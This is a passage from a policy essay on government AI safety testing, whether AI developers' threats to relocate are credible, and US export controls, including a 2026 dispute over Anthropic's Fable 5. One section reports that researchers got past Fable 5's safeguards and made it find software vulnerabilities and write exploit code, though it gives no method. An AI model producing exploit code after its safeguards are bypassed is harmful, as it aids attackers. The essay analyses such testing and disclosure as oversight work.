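The public record is also biased toward findings that led to repairs. A repair lets the company show that it takes safety seriously and helps the testing body justify its budget. The UK government (2025) announced that AISI was "already helping companies identify and fix vulnerabilities" before wide use, and this may well be true. But a company that rejects a finding does not want to publicise that, and AISI has a relationship with the company to protect. The public therefore cannot tell how often companies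 act on AISI's findings, since ten known repairs might have followed ten serious reports or a hundred.

The British government's headline statistics do not measure AISI's influence on developers. DSIT grouped AISI's work in 2025–26 under the aim of "technology you can trust". The only key indicator it listed for that aim was the percentage of adults who had recently encountered potentially harmful content or behaviour online. That figure would probably change little even if AISI transformed the conduct of every frontier developer. DSIT was already revising its indicators when it published the list.

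### Records that would settle the question

The most useful record would be a dated list of the flaws a company knew about before the government test began. Suppose the company had listed 40 flaws and AISI found 30, 24 of which were already on the list. AISI would have found only six new flaws, although a press release could accurately report 30.

The overlap would also allow a rough estimate of how many flaws both teams missed. AISI found 24 of the company's 40, or 60%. If its 30 findings were also 60% of all the flaws, there would be 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, so both teams would have missed about four. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice both teams tend to find the easy ones, so the number missed would probably be higher.

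Other records would answer different parts of the question.

| Record | Who holds it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws the company knew about before the test | Developer | Whether the government testers found anything new |
| Every serious finding and the company's reply, including refusals | AISI or CAISI, and the developer | How often a finding leads to a change |
| Results of a second test after the repair | Whoever ran the test | Whether the repair worked |
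| The launch plan before testing, with later changes and the reasons for them | Developer | Whether a finding delayed or limited a release |
| Decisions about training, with the evidence that managers considered | Developer | Whether a finding changed how the company built a model |
| Flaws found after launch in tested and untested models | Developers and outside researchers | Whether government testing goes with fewer later problems |

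Events in 2026 make the comparison in the last row possible in principle. AISI tested some of Anthropic's models before release, but not Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Researchers could check whether outsiders later found more serious flaws in those two than in the models AISI had tested. The result would be suggestive at best, because there are few models to compare, they differ in many other ways, and researchers cannot look for flaws as easily in a model that only selected organisations may use.

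Companies have good reasons to keep some of these records private, since a list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers and launch plans would help rivals. Software security offers a partial answer. Researchers in that field often report a flaw privately, give the company a deadline to repair it, and then publish. In 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explored how far this practice could work for AI safeguards. It does not transfer perfectly, because a developer may be unable to fix a jailbreak completely by any deadline.

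Without waiting for a new law, AISI could publish the least sensitive part of its records each year: how many serious findings it had reported, and how many of those developers had fixed before launch, fixed later or declined to fix. It would not have to name a company or describe a flaw. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending for Parliament, could check the totals against AISI's files.

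## When a threat to relocate carries weight

AISI could publish better records without a new law, but it would need one to see a model that the developer didn't want to share. Critics of such a law often object that companies will leave. That warning is sometimes serious, but in other cases the company would lose far more by leaving than by complying.

A threat to relocate matters mainly when lawmakers are deciding whether to give a testing body legal powers, because a developer cannot simply turn down a legal duty. AISI's present tests are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes one can decline it and keep its offices, staff and customers where they are. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI and did not have to relocate to do so. The threat may also affect voluntary testing indirectly, if ministers who want a company's investment discourage officials from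 pressing that company too hard.

### What a developer can move

A developer can move its legal seat, staff, computing power and future investment separately, and each move could free it from different location-based rules.

| What moves | What the move takes | Rules it could escape | What the country loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | New registration, tax changes, shareholders' consent | Duties on companies established there | Some tax, and authority over the parent company |
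| Staff | Persuading researchers to emigrate, or replacing them | Duties on research done there | Skills, income tax, future start-ups |
| Computing power | Chips, buildings and electricity elsewhere | Duties on training or running models there | Data centres and the work of building them |
| Future investment | Another site for the next office or data centre | Duties that would have applied at the new site | Growth it had hoped for |

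Future investment is the easiest to move, because the company abandons no buildings and asks nobody to emigrate. The reasons for moving it are also the hardest for outsiders to assess, because a developer that builds its next data centre in Norway for the cheap electricity can still blame British regulation.

A company can sometimes avoid a rule by moving only one activity. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, give the example of Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where copyright law has a fair-use defence, and so avoided liability under European copyright law while still offering the service to European readers. If a testing duty covered only models trained in Britain, a developer could avoid it in the same way, by training its models abroad while keeping its headquarters and customers in London.

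An American developer would have to move far more to escape the US government's authority, and Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the government could block the attempt.

### When moving would pay

A threat is credible if the company would gain from carrying it out once the government had refused its demand. For relocation, this means:

**cost avoided by moving > cost of moving + revenue and resources lost**

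By moving, a company escapes only the duties that the new country doesn't also impose. It has to weigh that benefit against the cost of new premises and payments to persuade staff to move, as well as less obvious losses, such as researchers who resign, months of disrupted work and government contracts that go to a rival.

How much weight a threat to relocate carries depends on the rule, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer has its headquarters and laboratory in Britain and sells its models worldwide. It releases two major models a year and plans five years ahead, so it expects ten releases. Each new model adds $10 million a day to its profits, of which $0.5 million comes from British customers. Moving abroad would cost $1 billion, plus $2 billion in lost staff and research time.

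| Invented rule | Cost of complying over five years | Cost avoided by moving | Cost of moving, with losses | Result of moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms based in Britain must have each model tested, at $5m a time | $50m | $50m | $3bn | Loses $2.95bn |
| Firms based in Britain must delay each release worldwide by 60 days | $6bn | $6bn | $3bn | Gains $3bn |
| Any firm selling in Britain must delay each release there by 60 days | $300m | Nothing | $3bn | Loses $3bn |

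The developer has no reason to leave over the cheap testing duty, so lawmakers could safely ignore a threat to do so. Under the worldwide delay, each day costs the company $100 million over the ten releases, and moving starts to pay once the delay is longer than 30 days. A delay of two weeks, long enough for a light round of AISI's tests, would cost $1.4 billion, less than half the cost of moving. The weight of the threat therefore depends much more on how long a test holds up a release than on what the test costs.

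The company would also have to guess whether its new host country would adopt the same 60-day rule. If there were a 60% chance that it would do so immediately, the expected saving would fall from $6 billion to $2.4 billion, less than the cost of moving. Lawmakers can therefore weaken a threat to relocate by persuading companies that other countries will follow, even before any have.

A very small developer that could move for $30 million might leave to avoid even the $50 million testing duty. But frontier developers usually depend on large teams and a great deal of computing power, which make moving expensive.

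### Why moving does not escape a rule on sales

The third rule in the table is a market-access rule, so a developer that spent $3 billion moving from London to Zurich would still have to comply if it kept its British customers. It could avoid the rule only by giving them up. If those customers brought in $400 million a year in profit, leaving the British market would save the developer $300 million over five years but lose it $2 billion in profit.

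Lancieri and colleagues describe this as a game with three steps. A government first regulates what companies do within its borders. Each company then complies, withdraws from the market, or evades the rule by moving the regulated activity abroad while still supplying the same customers. If too many companies choose evasion, the government can extend its law to conduct abroad. The United States did this with the CLOUD Act of 2018, after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe. The Act requires American companies to produce data under a warrant wherever they store it.

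The EU's AI Act can apply to a provider anywhere in the world if the provider's system affects the EU market. This removes much of the advantage of moving a headquarters, but Lancieri and colleagues point to a possible gap. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it is unclear whether that law covers training outside the EU. A developer might therefore still gain something by training elsewhere.

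A company can also stay where it is and arrange its business so that a rule does not apply. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) examines how firms might do this in response to the AI Act. It calls this "avoision", which means defeating a law's purpose without breaking the law. Lawmakers who concentrate on preventing relocation could miss these cheaper ways to avoid a rule.

Farrell and Newman (2015) argue that companies' exit options depend partly on political struggles over rules, rather than being fixed by globalisation. In the invented example, the same developer could gain $3 billion by leaving under one 60-day rule and would lose $3 billion under the other. Parliament would have created that difference by choosing whom the rule applied to.

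Making market access depend on following a rule works best for a large market. A company may find it easier to give up British customers than European ones, and it can withhold a single product without closing its business. Apple and Meta held back new AI models from Europe, citing regulatory uncertainty. The government keeps its rule in such cases, but its citizens lose the product, and a safety body has no released model to examine. Companies may instead apply the stricter rule worldwide, which is known as the Brussels effect.

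### How much the government needs the company

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between "exit", which means leaving an organisation one dislikes, and "voice", which means staying and complaining in the hope of changing it. *Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman, 1978) applies this distinction to capital that can cross borders. In the 18th century, Montesquieu welcomed movable wealth because it restrained kings, who could seize land more easily than money that merchants could send abroad. Adam Smith likewise expected owners of capital to abandon a country that subjected them to burdensome taxes and intrusive inspection.

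Hirschman was less enthusiastic about modern capital flight, because owners of capital could now use the threat of it to resist taxes on the rich and social reforms as well as arbitrary government. Similarly, an AI developer might reasonably threaten to leave if ministers demanded its model weights without protecting them from theft, but it could make the same threat against a modest safety test.

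Hirschman argues that capital flight is a weaker threat in the largest and most powerful countries because owners there feel they have nowhere else to go, so they put more effort into influencing policy at home. By this reasoning, the United States should have the least to fear from its developers' threats to leave, and Britain should have more.

Even a credible threat may fail, though. Clark, Golder and Golder's *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (2017) turns Hirschman's idea into a game between a government and a citizen, in which a developer can take the citizen's place. Suppose the government has imposed a duty that costs the developer 1 and is worth 1 to the government. The developer's continued presence is worth *L* to the government. Staying and complying is worth 0 to the developer, leaving is worth *E*, and objecting costs *c*. The outcome follows from working backwards:

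- If the government ignores an objection, the developer leaves only if *E* is greater than 0. This is the relocation condition in another form.
- If *E* is 0 or less, the government can ignore the objection and keep both the duty and the developer, so it never gives way.
- If *E* is greater than 0, the government must choose between the duty, worth 1, and the developer, worth *L*. It gives way only if *L* is greater than 1.
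- The developer objects only if success would leave it at least as well off as leaving at once, which means that 1 − *c* is at least as large as *E*.

The government gives way only if it believes the developer would leave and it values the developer's presence more than the duty. A developer that publicly threatens to leave would probably prefer to stay on better terms, because one with a very attractive alternative would have no reason to bargain and would just go.

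Both players in this game know each other's payoffs, but a minister and a technology company rarely do, and that uncertainty can make a bluff work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a minister thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer will leave over a safety rule. The developer's presence is worth $20 billion to the country, and the rule is worth $1 billion. The expected loss from keeping the rule is $2 billion, which is more than the rule is worth, so the minister gives way, although the developer would probably have stayed. Companies therefore benefit from keeping their moving costs secret, and lawmakers should ask for an estimate of those costs.

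Companies may not need to make a threat. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business has "structural power" because governments depend on its decisions about where to invest. Good Authority, a political science website, explains that rules on campaign donations cannot remove this power, since private companies would still decide where jobs go. *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy* adds that once a government has seen companies withhold investment and bargain over restoring it, the prospect of this happening again may be enough to influence policy.

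The bank rescues of 2008 show how this power can vary between countries. Culpepper and Reinke compare the American and British plans in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*. The US Treasury Secretary, Hank Paulson, wanted every major bank to accept government capital, including those that did not need it. When the head of Wells Fargo objected, Paulson warned that the bank's regulator would declare it short of capital the next day. Wells Fargo's future income depended on the American market, and it took the money. British officials wanted HSBC to join a similar plan, but HSBC, which earned most of its revenue outside Britain, refused and threatened to go to court.

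HSBC had its headquarters in London but could defeat the plan without moving them, because its income from elsewhere gave it leverage. Culpepper's summary for the LSE describes structural power as mutual dependence, in which the side that needs the other less is stronger. With a frontier developer that earns most of its revenue outside Britain, the British government's position is closer to the one it had with HSBC than to the one Paulson had with Wells Fargo. Britain may still offer something the company needs, such as scarce researchers in London, but the government cannot assume it has much power over the company just because the company is based there.

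### What happened when other industries faced stricter rules

Economists have spent decades studying whether factories move to escape environmental rules, an idea they call the pollution haven hypothesis. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) review this research in *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* and find that stricter rules can have statistically significant effects on where companies put their plants, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. But the effects on location, trade and employment are small compared with general trends in production.

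The OECD's *Foreign direct investment and energy prices* followed 3,364 listed manufacturers in 24 countries from 1995 to 2008, all of which already owned assets abroad. It used energy prices as a measure of environmental policy, because most climate and air pollution rules eventually raise them. It compared prices at home with those in China, which had the lowest prices in the period. It also held each industry's mix of fuels constant, so that a change in technology would not look like a change in price.

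When energy at home became 1% more expensive relative to China, firms' foreign assets rose by about 0.5%. The researchers estimated that a carbon tax of $55 a tonne, adopted only by developed countries, would raise energy prices by about 20% and the foreign share of firms' assets by 2.6 percentage points. Even this fairly high tax would lift the average share only from 27% to just under 30%.

The study also raises the possibility that lost investment does not come back. Firms that faced rising energy prices at home moved assets abroad, but the effect for firms that faced falling prices was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence of a permanent loss, because the estimate for falling prices pointed in the same direction as the one for rising prices but was too imprecise to rule out zero.

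These findings suggest that inexpensive duties are unlikely to make firms relocate. Dechezleprêtre and Sato cite figures showing that American manufacturers spent an average of 0.4% of turnover on complying with environmental rules in 2005, and that firms in industries such as steel and oil refining spent about 1%. Few companies would rebuild a factory abroad to save so little. A test that costs a frontier developer a few million dollars per release is probably a similar or smaller burden.

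The findings are a poorer guide to long release delays, which could cost far more than 1% of turnover. AI companies may also find it easier to move than steelmakers, since they can supply customers over the internet from almost anywhere. Lancieri and colleagues expect evasion to be cheaper for digital products than for physical goods, but they still describe it as "relatively rare", partly because companies know that governments can respond by extending their rules. The environmental studies count only moves that happened, so they cannot show how often a government dropped a rule because a company threatened to move.

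### Altman's warning to the EU

The best-known threats in AI involve OpenAI. On 24 May 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that OpenAI could "cease operating" in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, which the EU was still drafting. He objected to wording that might class ChatGPT and GPT-4 as "high risk" and so impose extra safety requirements on them (Perrigo 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*). He also said that OpenAI would try to comply and that the law was "not inherently flawed".

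Altman was talking about leaving a market, since OpenAI was already based in San Francisco and had no European head office to relocate. Only a threat to stop selling could work against a market-access rule, but it is expensive to carry out. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sees EU exit an option* (2023) argued that OpenAI had never intended to leave more than 500 million potential customers to Google.

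Two days later Altman wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). The remark had already annoyed some of the people he needed to persuade. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, said lawmakers would not be blackmailed.

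The EU passed the Act, and OpenAI stayed. The final law gave general-purpose models their own duties, which was closer to what OpenAI wanted than a blanket "high risk" label, but it is hard to credit this to a threat that lasted two days. Lancieri and colleagues find that European companies also influenced the drafting by appealing to international competition, and in their summary of the research they name the French developer Mistral among the companies that had some success. These companies had a stronger argument than Altman because the EU wanted AI companies of its own and they were already based there.

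### The campaign against SB 1047

California came closer to creating a safety body with legal powers. Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks before release and to be able to shut them down. An early version would also have created a Frontier Model Division, a state body to oversee AI safety.

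In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". Earlier that month the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had told him that it would hinder investment. Neither threatened to move a particular company. Kwon predicted what other people would do, which is harder to disprove than a threat and does not commit OpenAI to anything. A prediction can still influence lawmakers, because they care about losing jobs whether or not the company warning them would leave itself.

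Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter did not criticise "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. He also maintained that the bill would apply to developers doing business in California wherever they were based. If so, a company that moved to Texas but kept its Californian customers would still have been covered. Individual engineers might still have left if the bill had made research in the state less attractive, but the letter's main argument was that Congress should regulate AI safety instead of the states.

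Legislators removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill, a change that Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California’s AI Safety Bill* describes as a response to industry pushback. They did so before OpenAI's letter became public, so the letter did not cause the change. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the whole bill. Lancieri and colleagues say technology companies successfully pressed him for the veto by invoking the race to innovate.

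Industry pressure therefore probably mattered, but the role of relocation talk is uncertain. Companies also argued that the bill would slow innovation, weaken America's position against its rivals and duplicate work that belonged to the federal government. Any of these arguments could have led Newsom to veto the bill even if he didn't believe that any company would leave. OpenAI noted in its letter that others had already urged him to veto it. Of the episodes involving OpenAI, this one still bears most directly on testing bodies, because California gave up a proposed regulator after companies objected to it.

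### OpenAI's restructuring in California

A year later OpenAI had much more at stake. It wanted to restructure so that its business, controlled by a non-profit, could operate more like an ordinary company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were examining the plan, and charities and trade unions opposed it. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* reports that the dispute put $19 billion of funding at risk.

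In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed moving out of California if the state blocked the plan. The newspaper's unnamed sources described the move as a "last-ditch" option, according to SFist's *OpenAI Rumored to Be Considering Move Out of California* (2025). Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025) reports that OpenAI denied having such plans and said it was proud to be based in California.

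With an unusually large sum of $19 billion at risk, OpenAI could have found a move worthwhile if it had solved the problem. But that was doubtful, because Delaware was also reviewing the plan and a new office outside California would not have changed that. OpenAI would also have risked losing staff who did not want to leave San Francisco.

The restructuring went ahead in October 2025, after both attorneys general had decided not to oppose it, and OpenAI kept its headquarters in San Francisco. No public evidence shows that the reported talks changed either official's mind. They may have had an effect privately, since a leak lets a company give a warning while denying it. But the officials also had a chance to win changes to the plan through negotiation, which is enough to explain why they accepted it. The dispute also concerned charity and company law, so a government should be careful about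 applying its lessons to a safety test that costs a tiny fraction of $19 billion.

### Britain's postponed AI bill

Britain has delayed giving AISI legal powers even though no developer appears to have publicly threatened to leave over them. In July 2024 the new Labour government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation, that it would seek to place legal requirements on companies developing the most powerful AI models. Deniston, Edwards and Bond reported the pledge that day in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*.

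Ministers then repeatedly postponed the bill. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 did not include an AI bill, an absence that IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026) calls conspicuous. By early December 2026 the government had still not introduced one.

The government has dealt with AI through laws on particular sectors. DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) gives the example of the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test new products, including AI, in controlled environments. Sector regulation is sensible for a medical or financial product, since the existing regulator knows the field. It does less to justify leaving AISI without powers, because a general-purpose model does not belong to any one sector before its release. The government seems to have recognised this. An opinion piece in Computer Weekly points out that the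 government had listed frontier AI among the subjects that needed new Acts of Parliament.

Fear of losing investment may explain some of the delay. The government has courted AI companies, and its deal with OpenAI covered computing infrastructure as well as safety research. Kuo and Means, in *The Political Economy of Corporate Exit*, observe that companies may threaten to leave a jurisdiction in order to win concessions for their shareholders at others' expense. Lindblom's argument implies that ministers who already worry about investment may make the concession even before anyone asks.

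But there are other plausible causes. The US government had told CAISI to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, so a British bill could have caused a dispute with the United States even if every company had been willing to stay. The science of testing was developing quickly, which gave officials a reason to wait. Keir Starmer's government was also in serious political trouble by May 2026. Nobody outside the government can tell how much each of these mattered without records of what companies told ministers and what advice ministers received.

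In October 2026, the government proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which suggests that fear of relocation has limits. The government was willing to risk annoying developers once it was worried enough about hacking.

A right for AISI to test models before release would probably resemble the cheap duty in the invented example, provided the tests did not delay launches for long. If the right covered every model on sale in Britain, American developers with offices in London would gain nothing by closing them. If Google DeepMind left, it would have to replace or relocate its London researchers and would still face the same duty when it sold its next model in Britain. Ministers have more reason to take threats to leave seriously if they want the power to delay a release worldwide for months, especially if that power would cover only companies based in Britain.

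## Whether a frontier developer could leave its home country

Even if an American developer would gain by relocating, it may not be free to leave. In a February 2026 piece for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, Anders Woodruff argued that the US executive branch could stop a frontier developer from leaving the country and probably would. If he is right, American developers cannot credibly threaten their own government with relocation. This would help Britain less, because an American company can close its London office without US government approval.

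Woodruff's argument concerns a company that moves abroad to escape the US government's control. In 2025, OpenAI reportedly discussed leaving California, which would be a much smaller step. A developer that moved from San Francisco to Austin would need no export licence, and California could not forbid the move. Tesla moved its headquarters to Texas in 2021 and kept making cars in California. Moving to another state can free a company from some state rules, but the federal government keeps all its powers over it.

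Declining to expand abroad is different again, because nothing leaves the home country. In August 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay Nscale, a London company, $45 billion over six years for computing capacity. The deal gave Nscale a very large customer, but the data centre is in West Virginia rather than Britain, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*.

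### What the company would have to take with it

A company that wanted to be fully independent of the US government would have to move its chips, intellectual property, money and staff. Woodruff thinks the government could block the first three.

Chips are the bulkiest asset a frontier developer would have to move. It would need to ship millions of them, whereas smugglers usually move a few thousand at a time. If it left them behind and tried to buy new ones, the US government could threaten to cut chipmakers off from American equipment and software if they supplied the developer.

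A model's weights are far easier to move, since they are a very large file. But Woodruff expects the government would notice, because a highly capable model that appeared abroad without a long training run would look suspicious. The company's leaders could face arrest.

The US president can freeze assets and block transactions in an emergency, which would cut the company off from its American bank accounts and investors. Foreign banks that want to do business in the United States would also avoid the company, so it might struggle to pay salaries.

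Staff are the hardest part of a developer for its home country to keep. Woodruff accepts that individuals could probably leave with their own savings, but doubts they could compete using only what they remember. He also thinks the company could not organise a mass departure in secret, because hundreds or thousands of people would have to know about it.

Woodruff expects that the government would want to use these powers. He compares the shock of a frontier developer leaving to that of Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, announcing a move to Canada. Both parties treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security, and the Biden administration briefly had a rule requiring companies to keep at least half their computing power in the United States. Blocking a departure would also be easier than nationalising a company, because the president could do it without Congress's approval.

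The Trump administration has relaxed controls on chip sales abroad, which suggests it might also let a frontier developer leave. Woodruff replies that chip sales keep profits and jobs in America, and that officials can stop them later, whereas they could not easily bring back a company that had left. That is a good reason to expect officials to treat relocation differently, but it is still a forecast, and they have often changed course on AI.

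Some officials might also have been glad to see Anthropic go. In late February 2026 the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its services. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) treats the dispute as a measure of how far the administration would go to make technology companies comply. The administration could refuse to buy Anthropic's products and also let it emigrate, but in June it showed that it still wanted to control where the company's models went.

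### How far the statutes support the argument

Woodruff relies on two bodies of law. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, govern what companies may send abroad. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block certain transactions after declaring a national emergency.

His claim about chips is the best supported. Under the regulations, sending an item out of the country is an export even if the owner doesn't sell it. But a shipment to a friendly country is not necessarily illegal already. A Biden-era rule would have capped chip exports country by country, but the Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. The government would probably have to impose a new restriction to stop a move to London or Zurich.

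It could do that quickly, because Commerce can send a company a confidential "is informed" letter saying that a particular export now needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Woodruff overstates how far the rules covered model weights when he wrote. He says that moving the company's intellectual property would be illegal, but the rule that would have put model weights on the control list had been rescinded. Without it, a developer that copied its own weights to a server in Europe would not necessarily have broken any law, though the government could have changed that with a letter. Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues that weights are the clearest fit for export controls because they are the technology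 itself (Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

American export controls also cover re-exports, meaning shipments from one foreign country to another. A developer that had moved controlled weights to Paris might still need American permission to send them to Dublin.

The law has the least power over staff who want to leave. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. This can keep foreign researchers away from a model, but it does not stop anyone from leaving the country. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred Americans, wherever they lived, from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. But the statute ties that power to particular dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence,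 so it would be hard to use against engineers who joined a civilian laboratory in Munich.

IEEPA gives the president strong power over money, but its reach over everything else is less certain. It allows the president to block transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and a company moving abroad could hardly avoid such transactions. The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least in substantial part from outside the United States. An American company's decision to leave originates inside the country, so officials would have to argue that the threat was what foreigners might do with the technology. Woodruff expects that argument to succeed because presidents and courts have read the clause broadly.

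IEEPA also has an exception for "informational materials", which Congress added to protect the free flow of ideas. Nobody knows whether model weights would qualify. Bank transfers and office leases plainly would not, so the government would probably use IEEPA for the money and export controls for the chips and weights.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Woodruff considers that case "significantly different" from a ban on leaving, because tariffs are taxes and a ban would be an outright restriction. The Act's wording supports him, since it expressly mentions blocking and prohibiting transactions but not tariffs. A president who used the Act in another new way should still expect judges to read it closely.

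### The June 2026 export controls

Four months after Woodruff's article, the Commerce Department used export law against an American developer. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two models with the same underlying system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

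On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were American, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, describes the order as the first export control to target specific AI models.

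Anthropic obeyed the order but objected publicly. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt almost every new release in the industry. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The order made no allowance for this and, as written, denied access to AISI's British staff along with every other foreigner.

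The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that weaker models already on sale could find the same vulnerabilities. It later reported that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. That is good reason to think this bypass added little to an attacker's abilities, but it doesn't rule out a worse one.

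The order's legal basis was shaky. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review found that Commerce had cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China. But the order covered all foreign nationals and named no military-intelligence use. Commerce also cited a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

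Neither citation settled whether using a model counts as exporting it. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but never sees the weights or the source code. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and in a 2016 rule it said that potential access alone does not release a technology. The government's best reply is distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own on the answers. But the regulations also exclude compiled software from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein adds that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered such access.

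The dispute ended without a ruling. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that on 26 June Commerce let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. Tech Policy Press reports that the change also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Commerce removed the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also refused harmless requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research. Nobody outside the talks knows which of these mattered most. Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026)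 that it was unclear what changes had satisfied the Commerce Department, particularly on access by foreign nationals.

American testers ended up with better access than before, but export controls were a crude way to get it. Commerce had no published standard for when a model was too dangerous, and Anthropic had no defined process for getting the order lifted.

### What the June controls show about relocation

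The episode supports Woodruff's claims about speed and political will. One department acted without Congress or a public consultation, and the company complied the same day. The episode also showed that Washington would use export law against a leading American developer, which was only a prediction before June.

But Commerce was restricting who could use two models, and Anthropic was not trying to move anything, so the case is indirect evidence about relocation. It could make relocation look easier or harder than it is.

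The government's legal position would probably be stronger against a company that was leaving. The most doubtful part of the June order was that it treated remote use as an export. That doubt wouldn't arise if a company shipped its chips or copied its weights to a foreign data centre, because those are exports in the ordinary sense.

A ban on leaving might be harder to sustain politically. Rozenshtein observed that the government wanted to settle the June dispute quickly because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. A ban on relocation would have to last for years to be useful, and investors might worry about funding a company that could never leave.

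The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that export controls work only at physical chokepoints, where inspectors can, for example, count crates. This is a serious problem for controls meant to keep a copied file inside the country, but less so for controls meant to keep a company there, because a frontier developer depends on data centres that nobody can hide.

The controls may also have made leaving more attractive. Anthropic learned from them that its government could take its best products off the market in an evening. That autumn, it warned investors in its share prospectus that government actions could cost it revenue and customers, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). In the relocation condition, this raised the cost that a move would avoid. But the same government powers would also have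 made leaving harder.

### Renting computers, resigning and going to court

A developer might avoid the problem of chips by moving its headquarters to Europe and continuing to rent computing power from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Woodruff argues that the US government could then restrict the company through its suppliers. This argument is convincing if the company wants to escape US control altogether, but less so if it only wants to escape a duty that applies to firms with an American headquarters, because it could move and keep renting until the government extended the rule.

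Researchers can also resign one by one and start again elsewhere. Mistral's founders left Meta and Google DeepMind to start it, and no government stopped them. But they left without their employers' weights or data centres, and Mistral has remained behind the leaders. A government that feared losing expertise would have reason to worry about many such departures, but the original companies would stay where they were, with the same duties.

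Companies are building data centres in the Gulf and elsewhere, and a developer that trained its models abroad from the start would have fewer chips to export. It would still need new chips every few years, and the US government can pressure the companies that make them. Woodruff's argument is therefore stronger for the next few years than for the 2030s, when other countries may have built more of the supply chain.

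A developer could also challenge export controls in court, but this would be slower. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued over the Fable order on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the case is little guide to how judges would rule. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts Commerce's decisions from the statute under which companies usually challenge federal agencies, which leaves mainly constitutional claims and claims that the department exceeded its powers.

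A company with a winning case might still be unable to wait for the verdict. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, which is about $183 million a day. A 60-day freeze on all its business would cost it about $11 billion in sales before any judge had ruled on the merits. The June order covered only two models, so Anthropic's actual losses were much smaller.

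### Where the computing power and the money are

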